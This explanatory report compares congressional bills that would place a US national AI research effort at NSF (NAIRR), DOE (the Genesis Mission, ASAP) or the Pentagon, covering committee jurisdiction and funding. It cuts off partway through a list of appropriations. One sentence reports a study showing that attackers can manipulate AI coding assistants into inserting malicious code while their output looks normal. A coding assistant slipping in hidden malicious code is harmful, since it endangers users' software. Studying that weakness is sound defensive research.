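# Congressional proposals on who should run a US national AI science effort

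## How Congress decides which agency runs a research programme

Members of the US Congress have introduced several bills to organise a national federal effort to use artificial intelligence in research and to advance AI itself, but the bills name different agencies to run it. The CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing and data, at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Other proposals, connected with the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) and President Trump's Genesis Mission, build on Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories. The annual defense bills give the Department of Defense its own part in preparing for advanced AI. The choice of agency affects which scientists get money and computing time, how much they may publish, and which members of Congress oversee the work.

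### What the agencies do

NSF is a civilian agency that pays for research and does almost none itself. Scientists, mostly at universities, submit proposals, other specialists review them, and NSF chooses which to fund. Apart from medicine, it covers nearly all of science and engineering, including computer science. Grant holders normally publish what they find. NSF also pays for shared equipment, such as telescopes and supercomputers, which universities and consortia operate. Its budget has recently been about $9 billion a year.

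DOE owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. Its Office of Science, with a little over $8 billion a year, supports physics, chemistry, materials science and computing, partly through university grants but largely at the laboratories. Outside scientists can apply for time on the X-ray sources and supercomputers there, and pay nothing if they intend to publish. DOE also maintains the country's nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department. NNSA oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, where much of the work is secret and many staff need security clearances.

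DOE's combination of science and weapons work dates from 1946, when Congress transferred the atomic bomb programme and its laboratories from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission paid for basic physics as well as warheads, and DOE, founded in 1977, inherited both. Computing has since linked the two more closely. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and weapons designers have relied heavily on simulation ever since, so DOE buys some of the world's largest supercomputers for both the weapons laboratories and open science. That makes it an obvious candidate to run an AI programme, but a sponsor who picks DOE must also decide whether the programme will serve open science, weapons work or both.

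The Pentagon spends far more on research and development than NSF or the Office of Science. Most of that money goes to companies and military laboratories that develop and test particular weapons and equipment, and the work tends to become more secret as it gets closer to military use. A much smaller share supports basic research at universities, which the researchers can generally publish. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for the department's military functions, well over a hundred times NSF's budget. That total excludes nuclear weapons programmes, which Congress funds in other bills.

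### Orders, authorizations and appropriations

A president can start a programme by issuing an executive order to the agencies. The order can use only powers and money that Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it. The Genesis Mission began with an executive order, and Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the order committed no funding. Some of the first awards drew on a reconciliation act from earlier that year, which had given DOE $150 million and NNSA $115 million for AI. A reconciliation act is a kind of budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

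An authorization is a statute that creates a programme or sets out what an agency must do, and it usually states how much Congress may spend on it. Codifying a programme means establishing it in such a statute, so that ending it takes another act of Congress. An authorization normally provides no money, so the agency also needs an appropriation, a separate law that lets it draw on the Treasury, usually for one fiscal year beginning on 1 October.

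The amount Congress authorizes and the amount it provides can differ widely. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, with annual amounts rising from $11.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $18.9 billion in fiscal 2027. It authorized $16.7 billion for fiscal 2025, but NSF received about $9.06 billion, or 54% of that. The amount received is inferred from the Biophysical Society (2025), which described a House proposal of $7 billion for fiscal 2026 as a cut of 22.74% and a Senate proposal of $9 billion as a cut of 0.66%. The act authorized $17.8 billion for fiscal 2026, about twice the Senate's proposal.

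None of this broke the law, because the figures in an authorization do not bind appropriators. The final bills for 2026 also avoided the deepest proposed cuts. In many cases, the House had proposed far larger reductions than the compromise contained, according to the American Institute of Physics' policy news service (AIP, 2026). A large dollar figure in one of the AI bills is therefore the amount its sponsors hope for.

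Timing also affects when a new programme gets money. When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level and seldom provides money for anything new. In late 2025 the American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2025) told its members that the government would run on one until 30 January 2026. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, for the first time in its history according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. A programme that Congress authorizes during such a period may have to wait a year for its first money. Even money that Congress has appropriated may not reach a programme. *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (FAS, 2026), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, described a continuing dispute over "impoundment", the executive branch's withholding of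 appropriated money.

### Which committee gets the bill

Each chamber sends a new bill to the committee that covers its subject, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair largely decides which ones get a hearing and a vote. Committee leaders for the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027) took their places early in 2025, and several were new to the job (Zhang, 2025, *Congress Fills Out Leadership of Science Committees*). Two associations of social scientists published the line-ups for the science, commerce and appropriations committees, in COSSA's *119th Congressional Committee Assignments and Presidential Nomination Hearings Begin* and AERA's *119th Congress and Trump Administration Leadership Announced*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the four defense committee leaders.

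| Committee | Business relevant to AI research | Republican chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science, Space, and Technology | NSF; DOE's civilian research | Brian Babin | Zoe Lofgren |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | NSF | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell |
| Senate Energy and Natural Resources | DOE's civilian research and laboratories | Mike Lee | Martin Heinrich |
| House Armed Services | Pentagon; NNSA | Mike Rogers | Adam Smith |
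| Senate Armed Services | Pentagon; NNSA | Roger Wicker | Jack Reed |
| House Appropriations | Yearly money for every agency | Tom Cole | Rosa DeLauro |
| Senate Appropriations | Yearly money for every agency | Susan Collins | Patty Murray |

Which committees consider a bill to set up a computing centre for AI research depends on the official it puts in charge. If the bill names the Director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), it goes to House Science and, in the Senate, to Commerce. If it names the Secretary of Energy, it still goes to House Science, but the Senate version goes to Energy and Natural Resources. If it names the Secretary of Defense or the head of NNSA, it goes to the Armed Services committees in both chambers. Because House Science handles bills for both NSF and DOE, it can consider the two agencies together and give each a part. A bill that spreads work over many agencies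 may need the consent of several chairs, particularly in the House, which often refers one bill to more than one committee, and this is a practical reason to name a single lead agency.

Legislators' committee seats can also influence which agency they choose. They have the most say over bills that come to their own committees, so they have some reason to pick an agency within those committees' jurisdiction. Heinrich, one of the two senators behind ASAP, is the senior Democrat on Energy and Natural Resources and represents New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia. The other, Republican Mike Rounds, sits on Armed Services. Their seats may not fully explain the bill's design, since senators seek out committees that matter to their states, and Heinrich may well believe that the DOE laboratories are the best place for the work.

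Congress divides funding decisions differently from authorizing decisions. The House and Senate Appropriations committees each have twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee has its own bill and spending limit. NSF shares a bill with NASA and the Justice Department. The Energy–Water bill funds the Office of Science, along with NNSA and the Army engineers' dams and harbours. The Pentagon has a bill nearly to itself. An AI programme at NSF would thus compete for money with space missions and the FBI, while one at the Office of Science would compete with nuclear warheads, even though different committees authorize the warheads and the science.

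### Why the defense bill passes every year

Congress has enacted a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year since 1961. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills. This is partly because the law requires Congress to authorize most defense spending before appropriating it, and to specifically approve military construction projects. Many of the bonuses that keep specialists in the military also expire unless Congress renews them, and few members like to vote against a pay rise for the troops.

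Congress has no fixed deadline for renewing science authorizations. When an authorization for NSF runs out, appropriators keep funding the agency and its staff are still paid. Broad science authorizations became law in 2007, 2010, 2017 and 2022.

Members therefore try to attach other proposals to the defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues give two examples from outside ordinary military affairs. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, was first proposed by its sponsors as an NDAA amendment, and the 2019 act effectively banned government use of Huawei equipment. They also count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Late in 2024, AIP (2024) expected committee members to try to add their bills to that year's NDAA because it might be the last major law before the new Congress. Some of these attempts fail. AIP's *The Week of Dec 8, 2025*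 (2025) reported that the 3,000-page text for fiscal 2026 included the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies, but that negotiators left out the SAFE Research Act, a research-security bill that the House had adopted.

Congress could attach an NSF programme to the NDAA and leave NSF in charge, without giving any of it to the Pentagon. The Armed Services leaders would have to agree, and usually so would the leaders of the committee that would otherwise have handled the bill.

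The bill for fiscal 2027 has had much more trouble passing than usual. On 14 July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to proceed with its version, short of the 60 votes needed. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212. Lee (2026) attributed the Democratic opposition in both chambers to the war in Iran in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House had also tied the bill to a disputed measure on voter identification. Its version would authorize roughly $40 billion for DOE's nuclear weapons work, more than four times NSF's whole budget. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to the Armed Services leaders about the legislation in October.

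### The end of the 119th Congress

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law will then lapse, though programmes already in law continue. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill under a new number, and it starts again in committee regardless of any hearings and votes it has already had. This applies to the AI research bills and would also apply to the House defense bill, which House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) identifies as H.R. 8800.

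Little time remains before funding for most agencies runs out on 11 December (Vergano, 2026, *Science Policy Faces a Post-Election Shake-Up in Congress*). On 23 November, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee said Congress had yet to settle funding for fiscal 2027 (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

Democrats won both chambers in the election of 3 November 2026, so they will chair all the committees in the table. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a guide to the result by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the Senate majority chooses its chairs through seniority, party rules and internal votes, and that seniority has historically counted most. This favours the senior Democrats now in place but guarantees none of them a chair. The party's Senate leadership list, announced on 3 December, made Heinrich a deputy conference secretary but did not cover committees. In July,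 *Pennsylvania Republican eyes Energy and Natural Resources gavel* (Siegel, 2026) named Dave McCormick as a possible Republican leader of that committee, but whoever takes that post will not be chair, because Republicans will be in the minority.

In the House, Lofgren announced her bid for the Science chair the morning after the vote. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026) puts oversight of the administration first among her plans, followed by restoring support for scientific institutions. On AI, she wants "responsible regulations" along with innovation, but she does not say which agency should lead. Smith, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, spoke against the House defense bill in July, arguing that supporting it meant supporting the war. If Smith or another Democrat chairs that committee, the next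 NDAA will probably start from a rather different text.

New chairs can give a bill a hearing much more easily than they can make it law. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) counts 56 Democratic seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, so an AI research bill will need Republican votes in the Senate, whichever agency it names. President Trump can also veto bills, which OPB expects to make major legislation hard to achieve (*6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress*, 2026). Before the election, Daniel (2026) reported in *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress' House Science Committee* that Democrats on the committee hoped to keep pursuing bipartisan priorities while working to reverse the administration's science policies.

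## The case for the National Science Foundation: the bills to make NAIRR permanent

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law and keep it at NSF, which has run it since January 2024 without a law specifically authorizing it. The bill already has support from both parties, which any AI research bill will need in the Senate. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026.

### From task force to operations centre

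The defense authorization act (NDAA) for fiscal 2021 included the National AI Initiative Act, which created a task force to plan NAIRR. According to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, recommended the resource, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI developed the concept. The task force published its plan in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

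In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told NSF to launch a NAIRR pilot within 90 days. NSF (2024) announced the launch in January and said it met that goal. In May NSF and DOE named the first 35 projects, and CDO Magazine (2024) listed DOE's Summit supercomputer among the machines available, alongside several that NSF pays for. DOE has therefore supplied some of the computing for NSF's programme almost from the start.

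President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the pilot continued because NSF already had the legal power to pay for research computing. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for expanding NAIRR, according to *Two Years In*, an account by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner in the pilot.

In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run an operations centre, and a year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run the website where researchers find and request resources, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply them, and train users. The award pays for operations and management but not research or new machines, according to the terms in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence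 Research Resource*. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. For now, its place there depends on an agency decision, which a later director could reverse.

### What the pilot has delivered

Researchers and teachers can apply for time on a supercomputer, credit with a cloud company, or access to a dataset or an AI model. In early 2026 NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners. By September NSF was reporting over 800 research projects. Bruch's figure of about 900 includes educators as well as research teams.

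The projects vary a good deal. Researchers at an agricultural AI institute used NAIRR computers and a dataset of 134 million captioned images to train a model that identifies crop pests. A team at UC San Diego is developing a model to help plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. At the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, researchers showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output still looked normal. Cornell researchers built a simulated environment of ropes and knots, and found that AI systems untied simple knots well but did worse as the knots became more complex.

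NSF maintains that many teams would have found their work difficult or impossible without the pilot. That is plausible, but the published counts record only who received resources, not what those people would have done without them. NSF planned an evaluation for fiscal 2026, using methods such as interviews and document review. It was to examine either what NSF had learned from the pilot about designing a full-scale NAIRR or the pilot's early results, but not both.

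### What the 2025 bill would set up

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 2385, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), in March 2025. The bill would require NSF's director to establish NAIRR within a year of enactment and open a programme office with at least three full-time staff. A steering subcommittee with members from several agencies would approve the operating plan, review the budget and measure performance every year. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would chair the subcommittee and choose its members.

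A nongovernmental operator, selected by competition, would do the daily work, and NSF could replace it for poor performance. The operator could be a consortium that includes federally funded research and development centers. Nearly all of DOE's laboratories are such centers, so the bill would let a DOE laboratory help run an NSF programme.

Researchers, educators and students could apply if they belonged to a US-based university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research center, or to a small business that had received federal money. Large companies are not on the list. NSF and the White House science office could add categories. The bill excludes anyone who works for the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or acts on its behalf, but it does not require users to be US citizens.

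If Congress provided the money, NAIRR would have to offer four kinds of resource:

- computing, from both dedicated machines and commercial clouds, with an interface through which researchers can use AI models
- data, including curated datasets and a "commons" where researchers share data, code and models
- training and technical support
- access to testbeds, which are controlled settings for measuring how AI systems perform, in cooperation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

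A "significant percentage" of the computing would go to projects mainly about topics such as privacy, ethics, safety and security. The same clause covers any other topic that shows a project is in the public interest, so safety researchers could not count on getting much of that share.

The operator would set minimum security requirements based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and could add stricter tiers for riskier resources. It would also have to follow a 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research from foreign interference.

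The bill authorizes no specific sum. NAIRR could accept private donations of cash, services and property, and other agencies could contribute. The operator could charge fees as long as it kept a free tier.

### How the versions differ

The first CREATE AI Act dates from July 2023. Heinrich led it in the Senate, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who has since left Congress, led it in the House. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. OpenMined says the 2025 version added the power to take donations, which it attributes to tight federal budgets.

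Obernolte's rewrite of the bill for the June 2026 committee meeting went considerably further than the "conforming and technical changes" described in the House Science Committee's *Opening Statement*, a record of the votes. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), NSF must establish NAIRR only if its director decides that the pilot was successful, and the text sets no test of success and no deadline. NSF has publicly called the pilot successful, so its present leadership could easily make that finding, but a director who disliked the programme could never make it.

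The substitute also removes the steering subcommittee, the programme office and the advisory committees. This may change little at first, because NSF already has a NAIRR programme office, which NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* names as the overseer of the operations centre. Other agencies would lose their formal say over the operating plan, though the NSF director would still have to coordinate with an existing interagency committee. The substitute would also require DOE to support NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate".

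Obernolte had put a different version into a much larger bill three weeks earlier. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a discussion draft that he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its NAIRR section, 423, largely follows the 2025 bill but gives young companies wider access. It also forbids exclusive reliance on one cloud provider.

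| | H.R. 2385 as introduced | House Science substitute | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to establish NAIRR | Within a year | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful | Within a year |
| Oversight | NSF office and interagency subcommittee | NSF director | NSF office and interagency subcommittee |
| Outside operator | Required | Optional | Required |
| Companies that may apply | Small businesses that have received federal funding | The same | Firms under seven years old with fewer than 500 staff; designated start-ups |
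| Computing set aside | "Significant percentage" for safety, ethics, privacy and other public-interest work | None | "Significant percentage" for safety, security and other public-interest work |
| Private gifts | Cash, services and property | In-kind contributions | Cash, services and property |
| Sum authorized for NAIRR | None | None | None |

The substitute also differs on foreign ties. It requires NAIRR staff to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, and bars any institution that operates in a "foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Depending on how NSF interprets "operate", this could exclude American universities with campuses there.

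Heinrich introduced S. 4441 on 29 April 2026 with Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker. As Heinrich's office describes it, the bill is closer to the 2025 House text than to the substitute, with the same four kinds of resource. Its stated goals include "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and better access for groups underrepresented in science, wording that is not in the House bill's list of purposes. If both chambers acted, they would have to settle whether to require NSF to create NAIRR or let it decide.

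Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if they don't do so before this Congress ends. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors for the House bill, and gives the June committee vote as its latest action. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills in the title had reached the House floor. The House then left until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). For the Senate bill, AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) records only its introduction.

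The larger draft would be no easier to pass, because it would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), a far more contentious proposal than a research resource. In July, House members introduced the draft's rules for developers of advanced models as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

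### The argument for NSF

The sponsors first point to the cost of computing. Obernolte told the committee that, as those costs rise, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Booker similarly describes researchers "pushed to the sidelines" by the expense. A public resource would let these researchers study questions that companies have little commercial reason to pursue or would rather not see answered. The Louisiana work on coding assistants, for example, examined a weakness in a type of product that companies sell.

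NSF suits this purpose better than the other candidates because it mainly funds open research at universities. It also trains students, which the sponsors value as much as the research. Rounds expects the bill to help universities in South Dakota expand their AI work, and the pilot has already reached all 50 states.

The argument that NAIRR would help small firms is weaker under the House bill, which would admit only those that have already received federal money. A start-up without a grant would have to wait for NSF and the White House to make its category eligible. The Great American AI Act draft would make many such firms eligible without that step.

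The sponsors also argue from national security. Young says the United States cannot cede leadership in AI to China, and presents wider access as one way to keep that leadership. On this view, a civilian programme strengthens the country by letting more people do AI research, even though none of its work is secret. Heinrich and Rounds evidently see no conflict between making NAIRR permanent and giving DOE a larger role, since they are also the senators behind ASAP.

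### Objections and replies

NAIRR is tiny compared with private computing. The largest technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, while the task force's plan averaged a little over $430 million. That is still more than the $249 million that NSF's research-computing office awarded in fiscal 2025, according to staff slides from NSF (2026). Supporters can reply that testing a model or adapting one to crop pests takes a small fraction of the computing needed to build a leading model. The pilot's projects support this argument for access much better than they support Obernolte's hope that universities will keep doing the most advanced AI research, which would need far more money than any version of the bill provides.

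The pilot also depends heavily on the companies whose dominance the sponsors want to offset. In about mid-2025 UIDP, an association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the partners. A donor can withdraw, or offer only the products it wants students to learn, and the dollar value of an in-kind gift depends on the price assigned to it. Having 28 contributors makes the pilot less dependent on any one of them, and government supercomputers provide a base that companies do not control. But a NAIRR with no dependable appropriation will tend to supply whatever companies are willing to give. Heinrich put $30 million for it into the Senate's fiscal 2025 spending bill, but Congress never enacted the bill and instead funded the year through continuing resolutions.

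NSF's own position is uncertain. The administration asked for about $3.9 billion for the agency in fiscal 2026, less than half its recent budget, though Congress rejected cuts on that scale. Government Executive reports that NSF has also terminated many grants since April 2025, including some on deepfake detection and other AI topics. The administration's support for NAIRR gives the programme some protection, and NSF made the operations award after those terminations began. But codifying NAIRR would not restore the terminated grants, and computing time is of limited use to a research group that has lost the grant that paid its staff.

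Open access also carries security risks. A user might strip the safeguards from a freely available model or develop tools for cyberattacks, and a foreign government might recruit someone with an account. The 2025 bill provides for tiered access controls and audits of users' research. The substitute drops both and relies mainly on general research-security law, which requires applicants to disclose their funding and bars people who take part in certain foreign recruitment programmes. NAIRR is probably too small for anyone to train a dangerous new model on it. Altering an existing model takes much less computing, but anyone able to do that could rent the machines commercially, so NAIRR probably adds only modest risk.

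Keeping NAIRR at NSF does not guarantee that NSF will set its priorities. UIDP has written that NAIRR increasingly appears to serve only DOE's Genesis Mission. The range of projects in the pilot suggests that "only" is too strong, but the operations centre's deputy director describes NAIRR as specifically aligned with that mission. None of the House texts would prevent NAIRR from shifting toward DOE's priorities. The 2025 bill would even make the White House science director chair of the subcommittee that approves NAIRR's operating plan.

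## The case for the Department of Energy's laboratories: ASAP and the Genesis Mission bills

DOE already leads the Genesis Mission, a federal AI-for-science programme based on an executive order. Two bills in this Congress, the Homestake AI Act and the Web of Biological Data Act, would each give the department a biological data project. A third, the GENESIS Act, would make the mission permanent by giving the order the force of law. None of the three has become law.

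### ASAP: a goal without a lead agency

Heinrich and Rounds launched ASAP in March 2025, and CRA, the Computing Research Association, endorsed it that month. The goal is to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, a page from Senator Heinrich's office, the sponsors compare the investment they want to the interstate highways of the 1950s. They divide the work into five areas:

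- data: preparing existing scientific data for AI and collecting more
- computing: giving US researchers the world's largest supply, with the networks and energy to run it
- AI: building "copilots" that take over routine research tasks, and preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work
- collaboration: helping specialists from different fields work together
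- process: simplifying regulation and testing, so that vaccines reach the market in weeks or months.

The page names no lead agency, which probably helped the senators attract a broad coalition, since some supporters might have hesitated if the sponsors had already picked one. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE's Office of Science, is on the list of supporters, along with the Association of American Universities, most of the large AI companies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

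Senators Heinrich and Rounds invited public comments by 30 June 2025 in the *ASAP Request for Information*. They asked what roles Congress, the administration, industry, civil society and universities should play, and who should pay to build and run new infrastructure. They also asked how to measure the speed of innovation, so they had set their tenfold target before they had a way to tell whether it was met. The answers would guide legislation in this Congress, according to *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*, a release from Heinrich's office.

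The senators keep the responses private, but some organisations published theirs. *Comments to Senators Heinrich and Rounds Regarding the American Science Acceleration Project*, from the technology think tank ITIF, proposes dividing the work among agencies. ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, would hold a competition to build robotic laboratories that plan and run their own experiments. DOE's national laboratories would open similar equipment to outside scientists, and NSF's statistics centre would track how quickly researchers adopt AI. ITIF also warns that dividing work can be wasteful. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Navy and the Air Force all run weather forecasting systems, often with incompatible software, so they struggle to use one another's improvements. ITIF recommends that agencies share data formats and tools while each keeps its own system.

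In *The American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, SPARC, a group that campaigns for open access to research, recommends a law requiring immediate public access to research funded by any federal agency. The law would make a 2022 White House memorandum permanent. It would suit NSF well, but a programme that includes weapons work would need exceptions.

### Two biology bills for DOE

The Homestake AI Act, S. 4991, was the first bill to draw on these responses, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026). Rounds and Heinrich introduced it on 15 July 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (2026), DOE would collect animals, plants, fungi and microbes from at least five places with a range of extreme conditions, sequence their genomes and put the results in a database. Researchers could then use AI to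 search the database for possible treatments for cancer, diabetes or dementia.

The bill requires at least one site to be a mine more than 4,500 feet deep that houses an underground science facility. The former Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, Rounds's state, fits and shares the bill's name. The bill covers a small part of ASAP's data area and leaves out computing and regulation, so it does not show that the senators want DOE to run everything else.

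Todd Young introduced the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4770, a month earlier with Rounds and two Democrats, Alex Padilla and Andy Kim. The bill grew out of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Young chairs. The commission argued in April 2025 that the United States should treat biological data as a strategic resource, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' companion text, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), describes the design in detail.

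| | Homestake AI Act | Web of Biological Data Act (House text) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Collect and sequence organisms; plan a long-term store for the samples | Build a single entry point to biological data from many sources |
| Who runs it | DOE's under secretary for science | A national laboratory that DOE selects by competition |
| Timetable | Start within 90 days; stop collecting after five years | Test version within two years; full version within five |
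| Foreign access | Keep data from adversary nations and "foreign persons" as far as practicable | Limit access for adversaries and for countries that do not share their own data |
| Sum authorized | "Such sums as are necessary" | $500 million over five years |

The Homestake restriction could shut out scientists from friendly countries, even though the bill directs DOE to coordinate with genomic projects in Australia, Japan, the European Union and other allies. The Web of Biological Data Act takes a better approach because it bases access on whether a country shares its own data.

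DOE helped start the Human Genome Project in the 1980s, which supports giving it a role in biology even though the National Library of Medicine already runs major genetic databases. Both bills also provide for cooperation with other agencies. Under the House text, the chosen laboratory would have to work with NAIRR so that researchers can combine well-organised biological data with advanced AI models. DOE would manage the data, and NSF would help scientists get access to AI. This division of work is consistent with the record of Young and Rounds, who also sponsor the CREATE AI Act.

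Both Senate bills went to Heinrich's committee, Energy and Natural Resources. AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the earlier bill after its introduction.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

DOE was planning a large AI programme before President Trump returned to office. In 2024, it proposed Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which would have developed data, computing, models and applications at the national laboratories. Senators Joe Manchin, then chair of the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act that July to put the plan into law. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

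Trump signed the Genesis Mission order on 24 November 2025. Its centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, a computing system that connects researchers with federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI tools. Scientists are to train models on the data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their research. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and the mission's director, told the House Science Committee that by December DOE had already set up some supercomputers to run experiments and adjust them in response to the results.

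DOE began with 26 "challenges" for the mission and had 33 a year later, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The largest expansion came in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists more than 15 participating agencies, while DOE now puts the number at 20. The 18 challenges in the announcement range from childhood cancer to the upkeep of roads and buildings. NSF has a part in four of them and the Pentagon in six. Three involve NNSA: designing weapons components faster, qualifying new materials for the nuclear arsenal, and tracing nuclear material or explosion debris to its source.

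The administration gives two accounts of who is in charge. In the July announcement, the White House said the mission was "led by the White House". DOE says it leads the mission in coordination with the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. DOE builds the platform and Gil directs the work, but Kratsios announced the other agencies' contributions and answered for them before Congress. The difference could matter if DOE and another agency disagree over data or money, because Gil has no authority over NSF or NASA.

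### What the GENESIS Act would settle

Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the *GENESIS Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), H.R. 6360, eight days after Trump signed the order. Its one operative sentence gives the order "the force and effect of law" regardless of any other law or executive order. Kennedy said the bill would empower the national laboratories to bring AI, scientific data and leading researchers into one system, according to his office's release, *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence*.

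The bill would stop a later president from ending the mission without Congress. This would help a programme that Gil expects to take a decade, because laboratories and companies are more likely to invest in it if they expect it to last.

The bill leaves out much of what Congress normally decides when it creates a programme. It authorizes no money, adds no rules about which researchers may use the platform, and requires no reports to Congress. It also does not clarify whether DOE or the White House leads.

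Enacting an entire order can also make a programme harder to change. The bill refers to the text that Trump signed in November 2025, so later additions, such as the mission's new aims in quantum computing, would not automatically become law. If the order's provisions worked badly, the president would need Congress to amend them. The bill also includes the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", whereas executive orders usually tell agencies to act within existing law. If the mission's data sharing conflicted with a privacy statute, for example, a court might have to decide which instruction prevails.

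AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two cosponsors, both Republican, and no action beyond introduction. In June, Gil called for a bipartisan law codifying the mission and described active discussions in both chambers, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). No such bill appears to have followed.

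### How much money the mission has

Some of the mission's first money came from the 2025 reconciliation act. DOE's share was mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data, a step towards self-improving AI models. NNSA's share was for using AI to speed up its own work. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in awards, largely to its laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for a group developing scientific models, and four laboratories shared $40 million to build the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to other researchers. Zhang noted that DOE had opened some of these competitions in 2024, so part of the money was for work already planned.

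A $293 million competition followed in March 2026 and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October DOE had 297 projects under way at 369 institutions.

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing. Appropriators in both chambers turned it down:

- The House committee's bill would not fund the new office, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. It would give the existing Office of Science $8.525 billion, which the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* describes as $125 million more than in 2026, with increased support for AI and the Genesis Mission.
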